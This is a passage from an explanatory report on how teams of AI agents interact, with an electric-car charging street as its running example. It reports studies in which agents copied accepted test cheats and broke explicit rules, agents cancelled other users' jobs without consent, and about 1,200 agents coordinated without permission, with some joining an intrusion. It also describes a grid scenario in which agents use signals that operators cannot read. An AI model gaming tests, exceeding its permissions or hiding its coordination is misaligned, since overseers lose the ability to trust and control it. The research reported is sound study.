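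Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with code that passed the tests marked "accepted". If the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Later experiments, in which Vaid planted a cheat and changed one detail of the record at a time, provide strong evidence that the record caused the cheating.

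A third of team members had already cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record did. Both sets of instructions included the rule against cheating, so a remark about how grading works was enough to get many agents to break an explicit rule.

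Catching the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass a test that correct code fails. Approval also matters, since the share of agents who copied an accepted cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

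Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record didn't label anything as accepted. When the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When they posted warnings, it was only 12% at that point. Cheating did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, it did carry over within the same conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty.

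The results come from one kind of programming task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In an earlier study that Vaid cites, the difference between the two companies' models was reversed, and Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that one company's models won't copy cheats.

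### A shared goal that a computer can check

Large teams can also do very well. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lead agent and 999 helpers at Anthropic reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They started from a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from an earlier version. Agents on that earlier version had at first failed because they lost track of the project's state. The new team used a shared database to claim tasks and record finished work.

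Proving a theorem in Lean, a proof checker, suits a team of agents because the theorem is proved if every step is correct and the steps together imply it, and Lean verifies both conditions. This is an AND-refinement, meaning that achieving all the subgoals guarantees the goal. A program for detecting sepsis can still fail when all eight of its modules are correct, so somebody has to test the whole program.

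The agents working on the proof also had no competing goal. Anthropic did not rely on that one goal to control the rest of their behaviour. Each agent worked without internet access, and separate software checked every command before it ran. The result is good evidence that a thousand agents can coordinate on a precise goal, but little evidence of how they would treat a constraint that conflicted with that goal.

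### An owner for the whole

Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that a team must know the system-level goal and have the authority to pursue it. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's terms, some agent must be able to observe and control what the goal concerns. If the grid company ran all 100 chargers on the street, it could make one agent responsible for the 400 kW limit. That agent would need a live reading from the transformer and the ability to pause any charger. Telling all 100 agents to "keep the street safe" would not give any of them that reading or that ability.

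A leader can help even when agents serve different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) reports that when such agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. But a leader can also make mistakes, and other agents may check less if they think the leader is checking. A cut-off in the chargers that works without any agent would protect the street from mistakes the agents miss.

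The operator also has to test the team itself. A test of Mythos Preview working alone would not have revealed the 59-point gap on sepsis, and a test of the team on the news recommender would have shown a gap of only 3 points. The test team should have the same models, instructions and shared records as the real one, because a single sentence or an "accepted" label can change what agents do. Replacing the model is a reason to repeat the test, even if the new model does better alone.

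Such tests assume that the operator knows which agents form a team. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations coordinated without permission when they were meant to work in isolation, and that about 700 took part in an intrusion into another company's systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

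Törnberg argues that aligning individual models will not be enough, and that authority among agents should follow explicit rules, leave a record and be open to challenge. Törnberg draws on research into human institutions and acknowledges that their principles may not carry over to AI agents. For the sepsis team, this approach would mean logging every file the safety lead changes and giving the other coders a way to contest a change that makes the program worse.

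## What happens when agents serve different people?

The teams in those experiments had one operator and one task, whereas each agent on the street answers to its own household.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure, depending on whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

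Conflict, in their broad sense, means that agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. It doesn't require hostility. In the 2024 GovSim simulations, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and the best model kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Current models may do better. The blackout on the street counts as conflict if every household would rather pay 28 cents than lose power for two hours.

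Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else, as when pricing algorithms at German petrol stations apparently learned to keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors for these failures: private information, the way agents are connected, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, a lack of trust or credible commitments, goals and abilities that only the group has, and weak security.

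### One agent for everyone or one each

Paliskara and colleagues measured how much a group loses when each person has a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in which people share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, with a team of one agent per person. Agents could exchange messages in some teams but not in others.

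In the budget scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers leave jobs to run overnight. In one, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, the units in which language models process text, but the budget is 100 million. The first researcher needs test results for a launch review on Monday, and the second needs ten experiments for a paper. The third has routine checks that can be cut, and the fourth says Friday would be fine.

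All the jobs start automatically and take about 15 hours. If nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after about five hours, with every job only a third done. Dropping the routine checks, the job that can wait until Friday, and half of the experiments would leave enough budget for everything else.

Paliskara and colleagues scored each night by the value of the finished jobs, as a percentage of the best possible result:

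| Model | Team without messages | Team with messages | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |

Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Even the average number of active agents per team fell, from 2.6 to 1.6. Lower participation went along with lower scores, but this doesn't prove that inactivity lowered the scores, because the larger teams also faced different scenarios.

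Other agents did too much. The software let any agent cancel any job, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times a night. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two nights and Opus 5 never did. (A language model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against those of people.)

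Nights with such interference usually scored higher than nights without it in the same scenario, plausibly because stopping one job leaves more of the budget for the others. But the score is a sum of finished work, so it doesn't count the objection of a researcher whose job was stopped. A designer who thinks consent matters has to add it as a constraint.

### Urgent patients in a full clinic

In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients call a clinic that has no free appointments. To fit one in, an agent has to move another patient's routine appointment and find that patient a new time. Paliskara and colleagues counted a success only if the urgent patient was booked by the deadline and the displaced patient was rebooked. In half the scenarios, each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. In the others, the facts were spread over two to five calls.

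| Model | Scattered facts: team | Scattered facts: coordinator | Facts in one call: team | Facts in one call: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 85% | 71% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 60% | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 57% | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 45% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 68% | 76% | 83% | 92% |

Missing information explains only part of the gap. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Opus 5's agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents tended to offer a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department.

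Messages didn't necessarily help either. Opus 5 teams that could not send messages succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with about 70% for teams that could. All the agents in the clinic could read shared patient notes and the calendar, so they had another way to pass on information.

### What helped

For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader, an agent with no jobs of its own that either controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. Both versions improved the score at every team size. When the leader was also told to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

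Some of the leader's advantage may come from its instructions, which were to put the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares. This in effect gave the leader a welfare function. The coordinator was told only "Do your best for everyone", which leaves open what "best" means.

The software queue supports this reading. Four people each wanted a change approved before a deadline, but there was not enough testing capacity for all of them. In the hardest scenario, adding a leader without guidance made the teams perform worse. Telling the agents which changes mattered most helped far more, and Opus 5 teams that knew the priorities reached 97% of the best possible result without any leader.

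Explicit procedures worked best in the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to substitute an alternative for a same-day visit, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success across all 24 scenarios rose from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators had reached 84% with Opus 5 and 74% with Sonnet 5, but they did not have these instructions. The result shows that separate agents can do this job well, but not that they outperform an equally well-instructed coordinator.

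In the scenarios with a group order or booking, the main problem was timing. In one, four colleagues order dinner on a $92 budget, and one of them, who has coeliac disease, asks for two plain side dishes to leave more money for the others. Across these scenarios, someone had sent a request of this kind to the agent placing the order at least 94% of the time, but that agent often placed the order before reading it. Agents that had read the request honoured it in 56–68% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 19–36% for agents that had not.

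Paliskara and colleagues then repeated the failed cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% when the cases were repeated without changes. Letting only a designated leader place the order made almost no difference, probably because a leader can also order too early.

### What the coordinator has that a team lacks

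These experiments don't isolate the effect of having several agents, because the coordinator differs from a team in other ways. It has everyone's requests from the start. For the dinner order, it can also read all four colleagues' notes on food and health, while a team member's agent has only its own user's notes. A person might let a coordinator read such notes when it is shared with colleagues, but not when it is shared with strangers.

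The coordinator also had a mandate to weigh one person's work against another's. Any agent could technically cancel a neighbour's job, but only the coordinator had been asked to make that judgement. It didn't have to persuade anyone, and it had no user of its own to disappoint.

The simulated users were also honest about which jobs could wait. If real researchers knew that a coordinator ranked their jobs by urgency, one who could wait until Friday might claim a Thursday deadline. If the coordinator believed every stated deadline, it would then make worse decisions than it did with the simulated users.

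A coordinator would work on the street only if the households accepted its decisions about who waits. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that in an open population, there may be nobody who could appoint a coordinator.

### When everyone has the same good information

Sharing accurate information is a less intrusive remedy than a coordinator, but it can make agents crowd together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gave agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A had broken down and recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable. In controlled tests with two models, no agent tried A until its instructions described how A could recover.

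The later tests began with nine unfinished jobs and one round left. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, so at most eight of the nine could succeed. Every agent saw a correct record that A had just completed a job. Four of the five models sent all or nearly all their requests to A, so six jobs succeeded while B was idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to B and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

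Unlike the cars at the fast charging station, these agents were not acting in their own interest. If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a six-in-nine chance of succeeding at A but is certain to succeed at B. The agents received identical prompts and could not see each other's choices, so whatever made one choose A was likely to make the others choose it too. If nine agents each independently had a 74% chance of choosing A, they would complete 7.4 jobs on average. Telling the agents that nine of them were competing did not solve the problem.

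Giving each agent a different random number between 0 and 1 did help with some models. The prompt gave no instructions about the number. To check whether the numbers helped because they differed between agents, Ezaki and colleagues also gave all nine agents in a group the same number. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
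| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The two conditions with numbers used the same prompts, grouped differently. Sol sent almost the same share of requests to A in both, but when the agents in a group had different numbers, some chose A while others chose B. In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and usually chose B when it was higher. If all nine agents have the same number, a rule like this makes them all switch between A and B together.

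Haiku needed explicit instructions. When agents that drew a number below 0.22 had to choose B and all others had to choose A, Haiku and Sol both followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because how many agents drew a low number varied between groups. An assignment like the street's slot plan avoids this variation but requires someone to make it.

Crowding is harmful only when it exceeds capacity. If there had been six jobs left instead of nine, or a second round, sending them all to A would have done no harm.

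### Swings, chaos and sudden shifts

Agents that act repeatedly can also respond to crowding they caused. Ezaki and colleagues ran a version in which neither server broke down and all 16 agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 Luna agents first chose server A, which completed six jobs. The ten rejected agents all switched to server B, which completed two, and the other eight all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the agents could not see the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

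Charging on the street could swing in the same way. Suppose the cars can charge in an early or a late window, and the price in each window rises with the number of cars. If 60 cars charge early one night, the late window is cheaper, so all 100 agents choose it the next night. That makes the early window cheaper, so all 100 move there the following night. The load in each window then swings between 100 cars and none.

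If only a tenth of the cars in the more expensive window move each night, the number in the early window falls from 100 to 90, 81, 73, 66, 59, 53 and 48, and then alternates between 53 and 48. If a share m of the cars in the more expensive window moves each night, the busier window ends up with about 100/(2 − m) cars. That is 53 if a tenth move, 67 if half do and 100 if all do.

A steady load can still be too high, since 50 cars are more than the 42 that the transformer can supply at once.

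Both versions have negative feedback, which counteracts a change. When a window gets crowded, its price rises and cars leave. The swings happen because agents overreact to old information. Positive feedback reinforces a change, for example when agents copy their neighbours.

Suppose the agents copy their neighbours but avoid crowds. If n cars charge early tonight, the number tomorrow is

k × n(100 − n)/100

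where k measures how strongly the agents react. At k = 2.8, the number settles at 64. At k = 3.2, it alternates between 80 and 51. A small change in how the agents react has turned a steady street into a swinging one. Hammond and colleagues call such an abrupt change in a system's overall behaviour a phase transition.

At k = 4, the result is chaos, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until prediction becomes impossible, even though nothing in the rule is random. Allowing for fractions of a car, a street that begins with 30 cars in the early window has 87 there seven nights later, while a street that begins with 31 has 3.

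Real agents won't follow this formula. Hammond and colleagues cite mathematical work in which learning agents behave chaotically and chaos becomes more common as the number of agents grows. In 2025, they knew of no chaotic behavior among the most advanced AI systems, so the swings between servers are better evidence about language-model agents than this mathematical work is.

### The flash crash of 2010

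Financial markets have had fast automated traders for much longer. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9% in a crash that lasted 36 minutes.

*When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) explains that two kinds of trading pull prices in opposite directions. Market makers buy when others want to sell, which is negative feedback and usually steadies prices. Momentum traders sell when prices are falling, which is positive feedback. The crash began on a day of falling prices, when a large investment firm placed a big order to sell futures, which are contracts whose value depends on share prices.

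*Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) summarises what happened next, drawing on the official investigation and later research. The sudden fall in price triggered the risk limits of most market participants, whose systems automatically stopped trading. Some high-speed firms kept buying and absorbed most of the order. When they reached their own limits on holdings or losses, they began to sell too. By some accounts, they also passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised trading volume without adding real buyers. The high volume then made large sell orders go through even faster.

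The official report attributed the crash to the original sell order. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of individual trades in these futures and concluded that high-speed traders did not start the crash but made the price swings worse. Prices soon recovered, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades as clearly erroneous.

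A limit on losses is sensible for a single firm, but during the crash such limits took some buyers out of the market and turned others into sellers. Giving each agent its own safety limit can therefore make the whole system less safe if many agents reach their limits at the same time.

Hammond and colleagues suggest compulsory pauses when behaviour leaves a set range, and limits on how many agents interact and how often they update their strategies. A pause needs a plan for restarting, because if the grid company stopped all 100 chargers for an hour and then released them together, the load would jump back to 800 kW.

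### Scenarios for the power grid

Darius and colleagues consider how similar dynamics might arise in a power grid where AI agents trade electricity and help run the network. Their cases are scenarios constructed from existing research, not observations of a real grid.

In the first scenario, a favourable forecast for renewable energy leads several trading agents to buy electricity contracts. The price rises slightly, agents that follow trends buy more, and the trade press reports the increase, which attracts further buyers. Eventually a power station fails or some traders take their profits, and the price collapses. (A second scenario concerns pricing agents that learn to collude.)

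The next scenario adds agents that bet against the trend and agents that mislead others, for example by making small purchases that look like the start of a boom. Betting against a trend can steady a market, but Darius and colleagues expect this mix of agents to produce bubbles of unpredictable size and timing.

In the last scenario, agents that manage the grid develop their own signals for coordinating. The signals are efficient, but human operators cannot read them. An attacker learns to imitate the signals, the agents' cooperation breaks down, and the failure spreads until large areas lose power.

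The first scenario is the most plausible because each step resembles something that has happened in a market. Darius and colleagues cite research that found herding in energy markets during several crises. They don't expect real trading agents to follow prices blindly forever, but they say even a short period of imitation could do damage.

The last scenario requires more steps, and there is evidence only for some of them separately. Agents have developed their own signals in simulations, and a cyberattack in Ukraine cut power to about 225,000 households in 2015, but that attack did not exploit such signals. A company could test for herding by running many copies of its trading agent on the same forecast. Testing the last scenario would require agents that had already developed a private code, and a way to tell when an attacker was using it.

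## How are effects on people assessed?

An impact assessment works out what a system changes for each group of people, ideally before it is in use. Unlike hazard analysis, it also covers gains, everyday losses and how both are distributed among those groups. In the worst of the grid scenarios, for example, large areas lose power, but the number of homes affected is only a rough guide to the harm, because two hours without electricity is a nuisance to most people but may kill someone on a ventilator.

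### An assessment of the street

The assessor has to find out who is affected. The owners of the 100 cars are easy to identify, because they are customers. Others are affected without having chosen an agent, such as the resident on the ventilator, who may not drive, and the friends, colleagues and doctors whose names appear in the owners' calendars. The grid company may not know about the ventilator until it asks the residents, which is a practical reason to consult them.

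The assessor then needs a baseline. If, before the agents arrived, owners set timers by hand to different hours of the night, paid 12 cents per kWh, and never overloaded the transformer, then the agents caused the blackout relative to that baseline. If everyone instead used to plug in at 6 p.m., the same 100 cars would have overloaded the transformer until 8 p.m. and caused a blackout then, so the agents only moved it to the early morning. Whether the move did any harm would depend, for example, on whether the resident could have got help more easily at 8 p.m.

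With the hand-set timers as the baseline, the assessment might look like this:

| People affected | Interest | Change | Seriousness | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car owners | Cost of charging | Each saves 28 cents | Minor gain | Not needed |
| All residents | Electricity | No power from 4 to 6 a.m. | Minor for most | Yes |
| Resident on the ventilator | Life and health | No ventilator from 5 to 6 a.m. | Possibly fatal | Perhaps not |
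| People in the calendars | Privacy | Agents can read their details | Depends on the details | Not after a leak |

The assessor also estimates how likely each change is. The blackout will happen every night that prices and charging are at these levels, whereas a leak from a calendar is only possible.

The savings come to 28 euros and are spread evenly, while the most serious danger falls on one person. An average per household would hide this difference. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), guidance from the Council of Europe (a European human-rights organisation separate from the EU), therefore recommends looking at each group's exposure, meaning the share of the group that suffers the harm. Very few of the street's residents risk their lives in a power cut, but everyone who depends on electrical medical equipment does.

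HUDERIA treats severity as a combination of scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility. It gives no formula for combining these with probability, so anyone who wants a single score has to choose a welfare function. It does advise assessors to consider grave harms to a few people as well as slight harms to many.

The guidance also ranks the possible responses. Avoiding the harm is best, followed by reducing it, restoring people to their earlier situation, and compensating them. On the street, the slot plan would avoid the overload, a longer-lasting battery for the ventilator would reduce the danger from any power cut, and compensation would be of no use to a resident who had died.

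### What the main instruments require

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society throughout the system's life, from design to monitoring after release (ISO, 2025). It covers people and societies affected by "an AI system and its foreseeable applications" (IEC, 2025).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is updating its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *Map* describes one of the framework's four functions, which is to establish the context in which a system will operate. That context includes the users, the setting, and possible benefits and harms to individuals, communities, society and the planet. A later item, reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Map*, covers the likelihood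 and size of each impact. Evidence can come from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders.

Under *Article 27* of the EU AI Act, certain deployers of high-risk AI systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. ("Deployer" here means roughly the same as "operator" elsewhere in this subject.) The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. For example, it would cover a public hospital that uses AI to triage emergency patients.

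The deployer has to describe how it will use the system and how often, which groups are likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to a supervisory authority and updates the assessment when it considers any of this to have changed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems already in use by 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

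The amendment also lets deployers fill in parts of the assessment by referring to one they have already made under data-protection law. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection. In the street example, an assessor who took that shortcut would examine the agents' access to calendars but could miss the ventilator.

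Article 27 would probably not apply to the street. A household that runs an agent for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act. The grid company's pricing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, because the amended rules do not treat software that only improves efficiency or convenience as a safety component. An AI system that the company used to protect the transformer could well be high-risk, but Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, which includes electricity supply. Other laws on electricity and safety would still apply.

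HUDERIA is not legally binding either. It accompanies a treaty on AI and human rights, which the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Parties may use HUDERIA or another method to meet the treaty's requirements for managing risks and impacts. HUDERIA also includes "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all. One is how much risk AI would add, with the existing process as the baseline.

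### One system at a time

Under the ISO/IEC standard, NIST's Map function and Article 27, each assessment covers a single AI system. For the street, this would produce 100 assessments, each comparing the actual night with one on which a single agent was switched off. Each would show a saving of 28 cents and no effect on the blackout, since the other 99 cars would have caused it anyway. Adding up the results gives 28 euros of benefit and no harm.

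To find the harm, the assessor has to compare all 100 agents running with none of them running. Assessing each agent as if it were the only one on the street would miss it, because a single car raises the load from 100 to 107 kW, which is harmless.

Article 27 allows a deployer to rely on an earlier assessment "in similar cases", which is sensible when both systems affect their users in the same way. But the hundredth charging agent can have a different effect from the first even if the software is identical. The duty to update might lead to a reassessment, provided the deployer notices how many other agents have been added. An assessor using NIST's framework could also record other agents as part of the setting, but would have to think of doing so.

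HUDERIA comes closest to covering interactions between systems. Its questions about scope include whether a system could contribute to wider harm when it operates alongside others with similar purposes or effects. An assessor who asked this about one charging agent would have to consider the transformer it shares with other agents. But HUDERIA lets the assessor decide how to answer the question, and the maker of one agent may have no way of knowing how many others are on the street.

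The grid company does know, or could find out. It is therefore better to assess the shared resource, in this case the transformer and everything that draws power from it. The grid company could assess all the agents together and repeat the assessment when their number or behaviour changes. In an open population, it may be unclear who should do this, because nobody runs the resource.

### From the system to society

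Tests of a system also tend to cover only part of what matters to people. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed evaluating generative AI in three layers. The capability layer covers what the system does when tested by itself, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment. They found that most existing safety evaluations covered only the capability layer.

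A capability test could check whether a charging agent predicts the next day's driving and has the car ready on time. A study of its users might find that owners stop checking the car, or override the agent whenever they feel anxious about the battery. The blackout belongs to the systemic layer, and an agent that does well in the other two layers could still help cause it.

Later work puts more emphasis on the links between the layers. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) proposes evaluating the machine, the people using it and the society around them as a loop in which each changes the others. One of its cases is software that estimates house values. If buyers and sellers rely on the estimates, these can influence sale prices, which can then feed into later estimates. An evaluator who only compared each estimate with the eventual sale price might judge the software accurate when the estimate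 had helped to set the price.

Charging agents that learn from past prices could be in a similar loop, which an evaluation would miss if it assessed the layers one at a time.

Layers help an evaluator decide where to look. To measure the effect of agents on a whole street, the evaluator still has to find out what would have happened without the agents.

### When comparing users with non-users misleads

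Researchers usually assess effects on people with a trial in which some people get the agent and others don't. Such a trial normally assumes that one person's agent does not change another person's result. Statisticians call violations of this assumption interference.

Suppose the street has a much larger transformer, and electricity gets more expensive when more cars charge at once. Ten households try charging agents. Their cars barely affect the price, so they pay 10 cents per kWh from 2 to 4 a.m. instead of the usual 12 cents. Each saves 28 cents a night, or about 2 euros a week. The trial is accurate, and the agents' maker advertises this saving.

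All 100 households then get an agent. The cheap hours fill up, and the price in those hours rises to 11.8 cents. Each household now saves 2.8 cents a night, or about 20 cents a week. The street as a whole saves 20 euros a week, the same as when only ten households had agents, and not the 200 euros expected from multiplying the trial's saving per household by 100.

Interference can also affect the people without agents, which makes the comparison with them unreliable. Suppose 50 households get agents by lottery, and this raises the price of electricity in the cheap hours from 10 to 11 cents. Every home on the street also has a water heater on a timer, which uses 7 kWh during those hours.

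| Change in nightly cost | With an agent | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 14 cents less | No change |
| Water heater | 7 cents more | 7 cents more |
| Total | 7 cents less | 7 cents more |

The trial compares the two groups and estimates that agents save their users 14 cents a night. The users actually save half of that, and the other households lose as much as the users gain, so the street as a whole saves nothing. The estimate is too high because, although the lottery made the two groups alike at the start, one group still affected the other.

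The Alberta experiment largely avoided interference because the transformers its cars shared were hypothetical and the cars were too few to affect the wholesale price. This made the comparison with the control group cleaner, but it also meant the experiment could not measure how cars affect each other through prices.

### Trials of whole streets

One remedy is to assign agents by street instead of by household. If every home on a street gets an agent, or none does, the result includes the effects neighbours have on each other. Researchers can also give agents to 10 homes on some streets, 50 on others and all 100 on the rest, to see how the savings shrink as more people join.

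The drawback is that such trials need far more people. Homes on the same street resemble each other, so the hundredth home adds less information than the first. The usual formula for the effective number of participants is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of households, m is the number on each street, and ρ is the share of the variation between households that comes from differences between streets. With 20 streets of 100 households and a ρ of only 0.05, the 2,000 households are worth about as much as 336 independent ones. Streets can also affect each other through the national price of electricity, if enough of them get agents.

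A company with only one street could turn all the agents on in some weeks and off in others, in random order, and compare the two sets of weeks. This works badly when effects last from one week into the next. For example, a car with a large battery may start an "off" week fully charged by the agent. Researchers might discard the first few nights of each week to reduce this problem, but that would not help with slow effects such as wear on the transformer, which builds up over years and cannot be assigned to any one week.

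Another option is to introduce the agents in stages. HUDERIA lists this as a way to reduce harm, because problems can come to light while few people are exposed. But harm that begins at a threshold may give no warning. Suppose the grid company returns to the original transformer, with its limit of 400 kW, and doubles the number of agents each month:

| Agents charging at once | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|
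| 10 | 170 kW | No overload |
| 20 | 240 kW | No overload |
| 40 | 380 kW | No overload |
| 80 | 660 kW | Blackout |

A company that only counted blackouts would have recorded three successful months before the failure. If it had also measured the load, it would have known after the second month that each agent adds 7 kW and that the limit allows 42. When a company introduces agents in stages, it can also mistake the effect of other changes, such as the arrival of winter, for the effect of the agents. Introducing them on different streets at different times, in random order, makes the two easier to separate.

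Simulation avoids these problems, and it is the only acceptable way to study some failures, since researchers shouldn't cause a real blackout to study its effects on residents. But the results depend on the assumptions. Most of the studies in Hirth's review treated prices as fixed, which rules out the interference that made the savings in the example disappear. A simulation of language-model agents also has to include the people who override them, ignore them or switch them off. For the street, it would make sense to simulate all 100 agents first, then introduce them in stages and check at each stage whether the load and the overrides match the simulation.

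### Evaluation in practice

Few projects get that far. Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, reviewed 112 papers about AI agents for purposes such as health care, disaster response and public administration. They classified each paper by its main form of evaluation:

| Main form of evaluation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Conceptual study | 36 |
| Simulation | 30 |
| Offline benchmark | 12 |
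| User study | 11 |
| Field study | 5 |

The scheme also had categories for literature reviews and mixed methods, which presumably account for the other 18 papers. In a separate count, 23 papers reported a small-scale test and five reported use in the field. Papers about agents built on language models reported either a test or field use at about the same rate as papers about older kinds of agent (26% and 22%).

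The review also found that 82 of the papers named no place where the system would be used, and another 16 claimed only a broad or global scope. Papers on institutions and social policy were the least specific, and none of the 47 named a country, city, region or particular population. Without such details, assessors can hardly begin, because they cannot tell who would be affected or what those people rely on now.

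These counts are approximate. Two language models labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts, and one of the researchers independently labelled 50 of them. Each model agreed with the researcher in 70% of cases on whether a system had been used in the real world. Those 50 deliberately included papers on which the models disagreed, so agreement was probably better across the whole set. Some papers may describe a field test or a location that their abstracts leave out. Still, the number of field studies would have to be several times higher to change the overall conclusion.

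Nemkova and colleagues want the evidence for a system to match the claims made about it. A simulation can show how agents coordinate, for example, but not that a community benefits. They don't argue that every system should be deployed, since deploying one too early can hurt people. In *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) identified a related gap in earlier surveys of AI agents, which seldom connect long-term social effects with technical design.

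Field studies of agents that affect one another are even harder to find, especially trials that compare whole groups with and without such agents. The closest example may be research on German petrol stations that used pricing algorithms, which were simpler than today's agents. The economists could not assign the software at random, and had to infer from price movements which stations had adopted it. But they compared local markets as well as single stations, so they could detect an effect they would have missed by studying one adopter at a time. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both had apparently adopted the software, but not if only one had.

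## How are economic effects measured, and can market rules improve them?

The higher margins at the German petrol stations helped the owners and hurt the drivers, so an assessor needs more than one measure to judge such a market.

### Surplus and who receives it

Suppose a resident of the street sells emergency charges from a large home battery. Each charge costs the owner 2 euros to supply, and three neighbours would pay at most 10, 7 and 4 euros. If the owner has to set one price for everyone, 7 euros is the most profitable, and only the first two neighbours buy.

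Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the price. Producer surplus is the difference between the price and the seller's cost. Now the owner installs a selling agent, which works out the most each neighbour would pay and charges them 10, 7 and 4 euros respectively.

| | One price | Personal prices |
|---|---|---|
| Charges sold | 2 | 3 |
| Consumer surplus | 3 euros | 0 |
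| Producer surplus | 10 euros | 15 euros |
| Total surplus | 13 euros | 15 euros |

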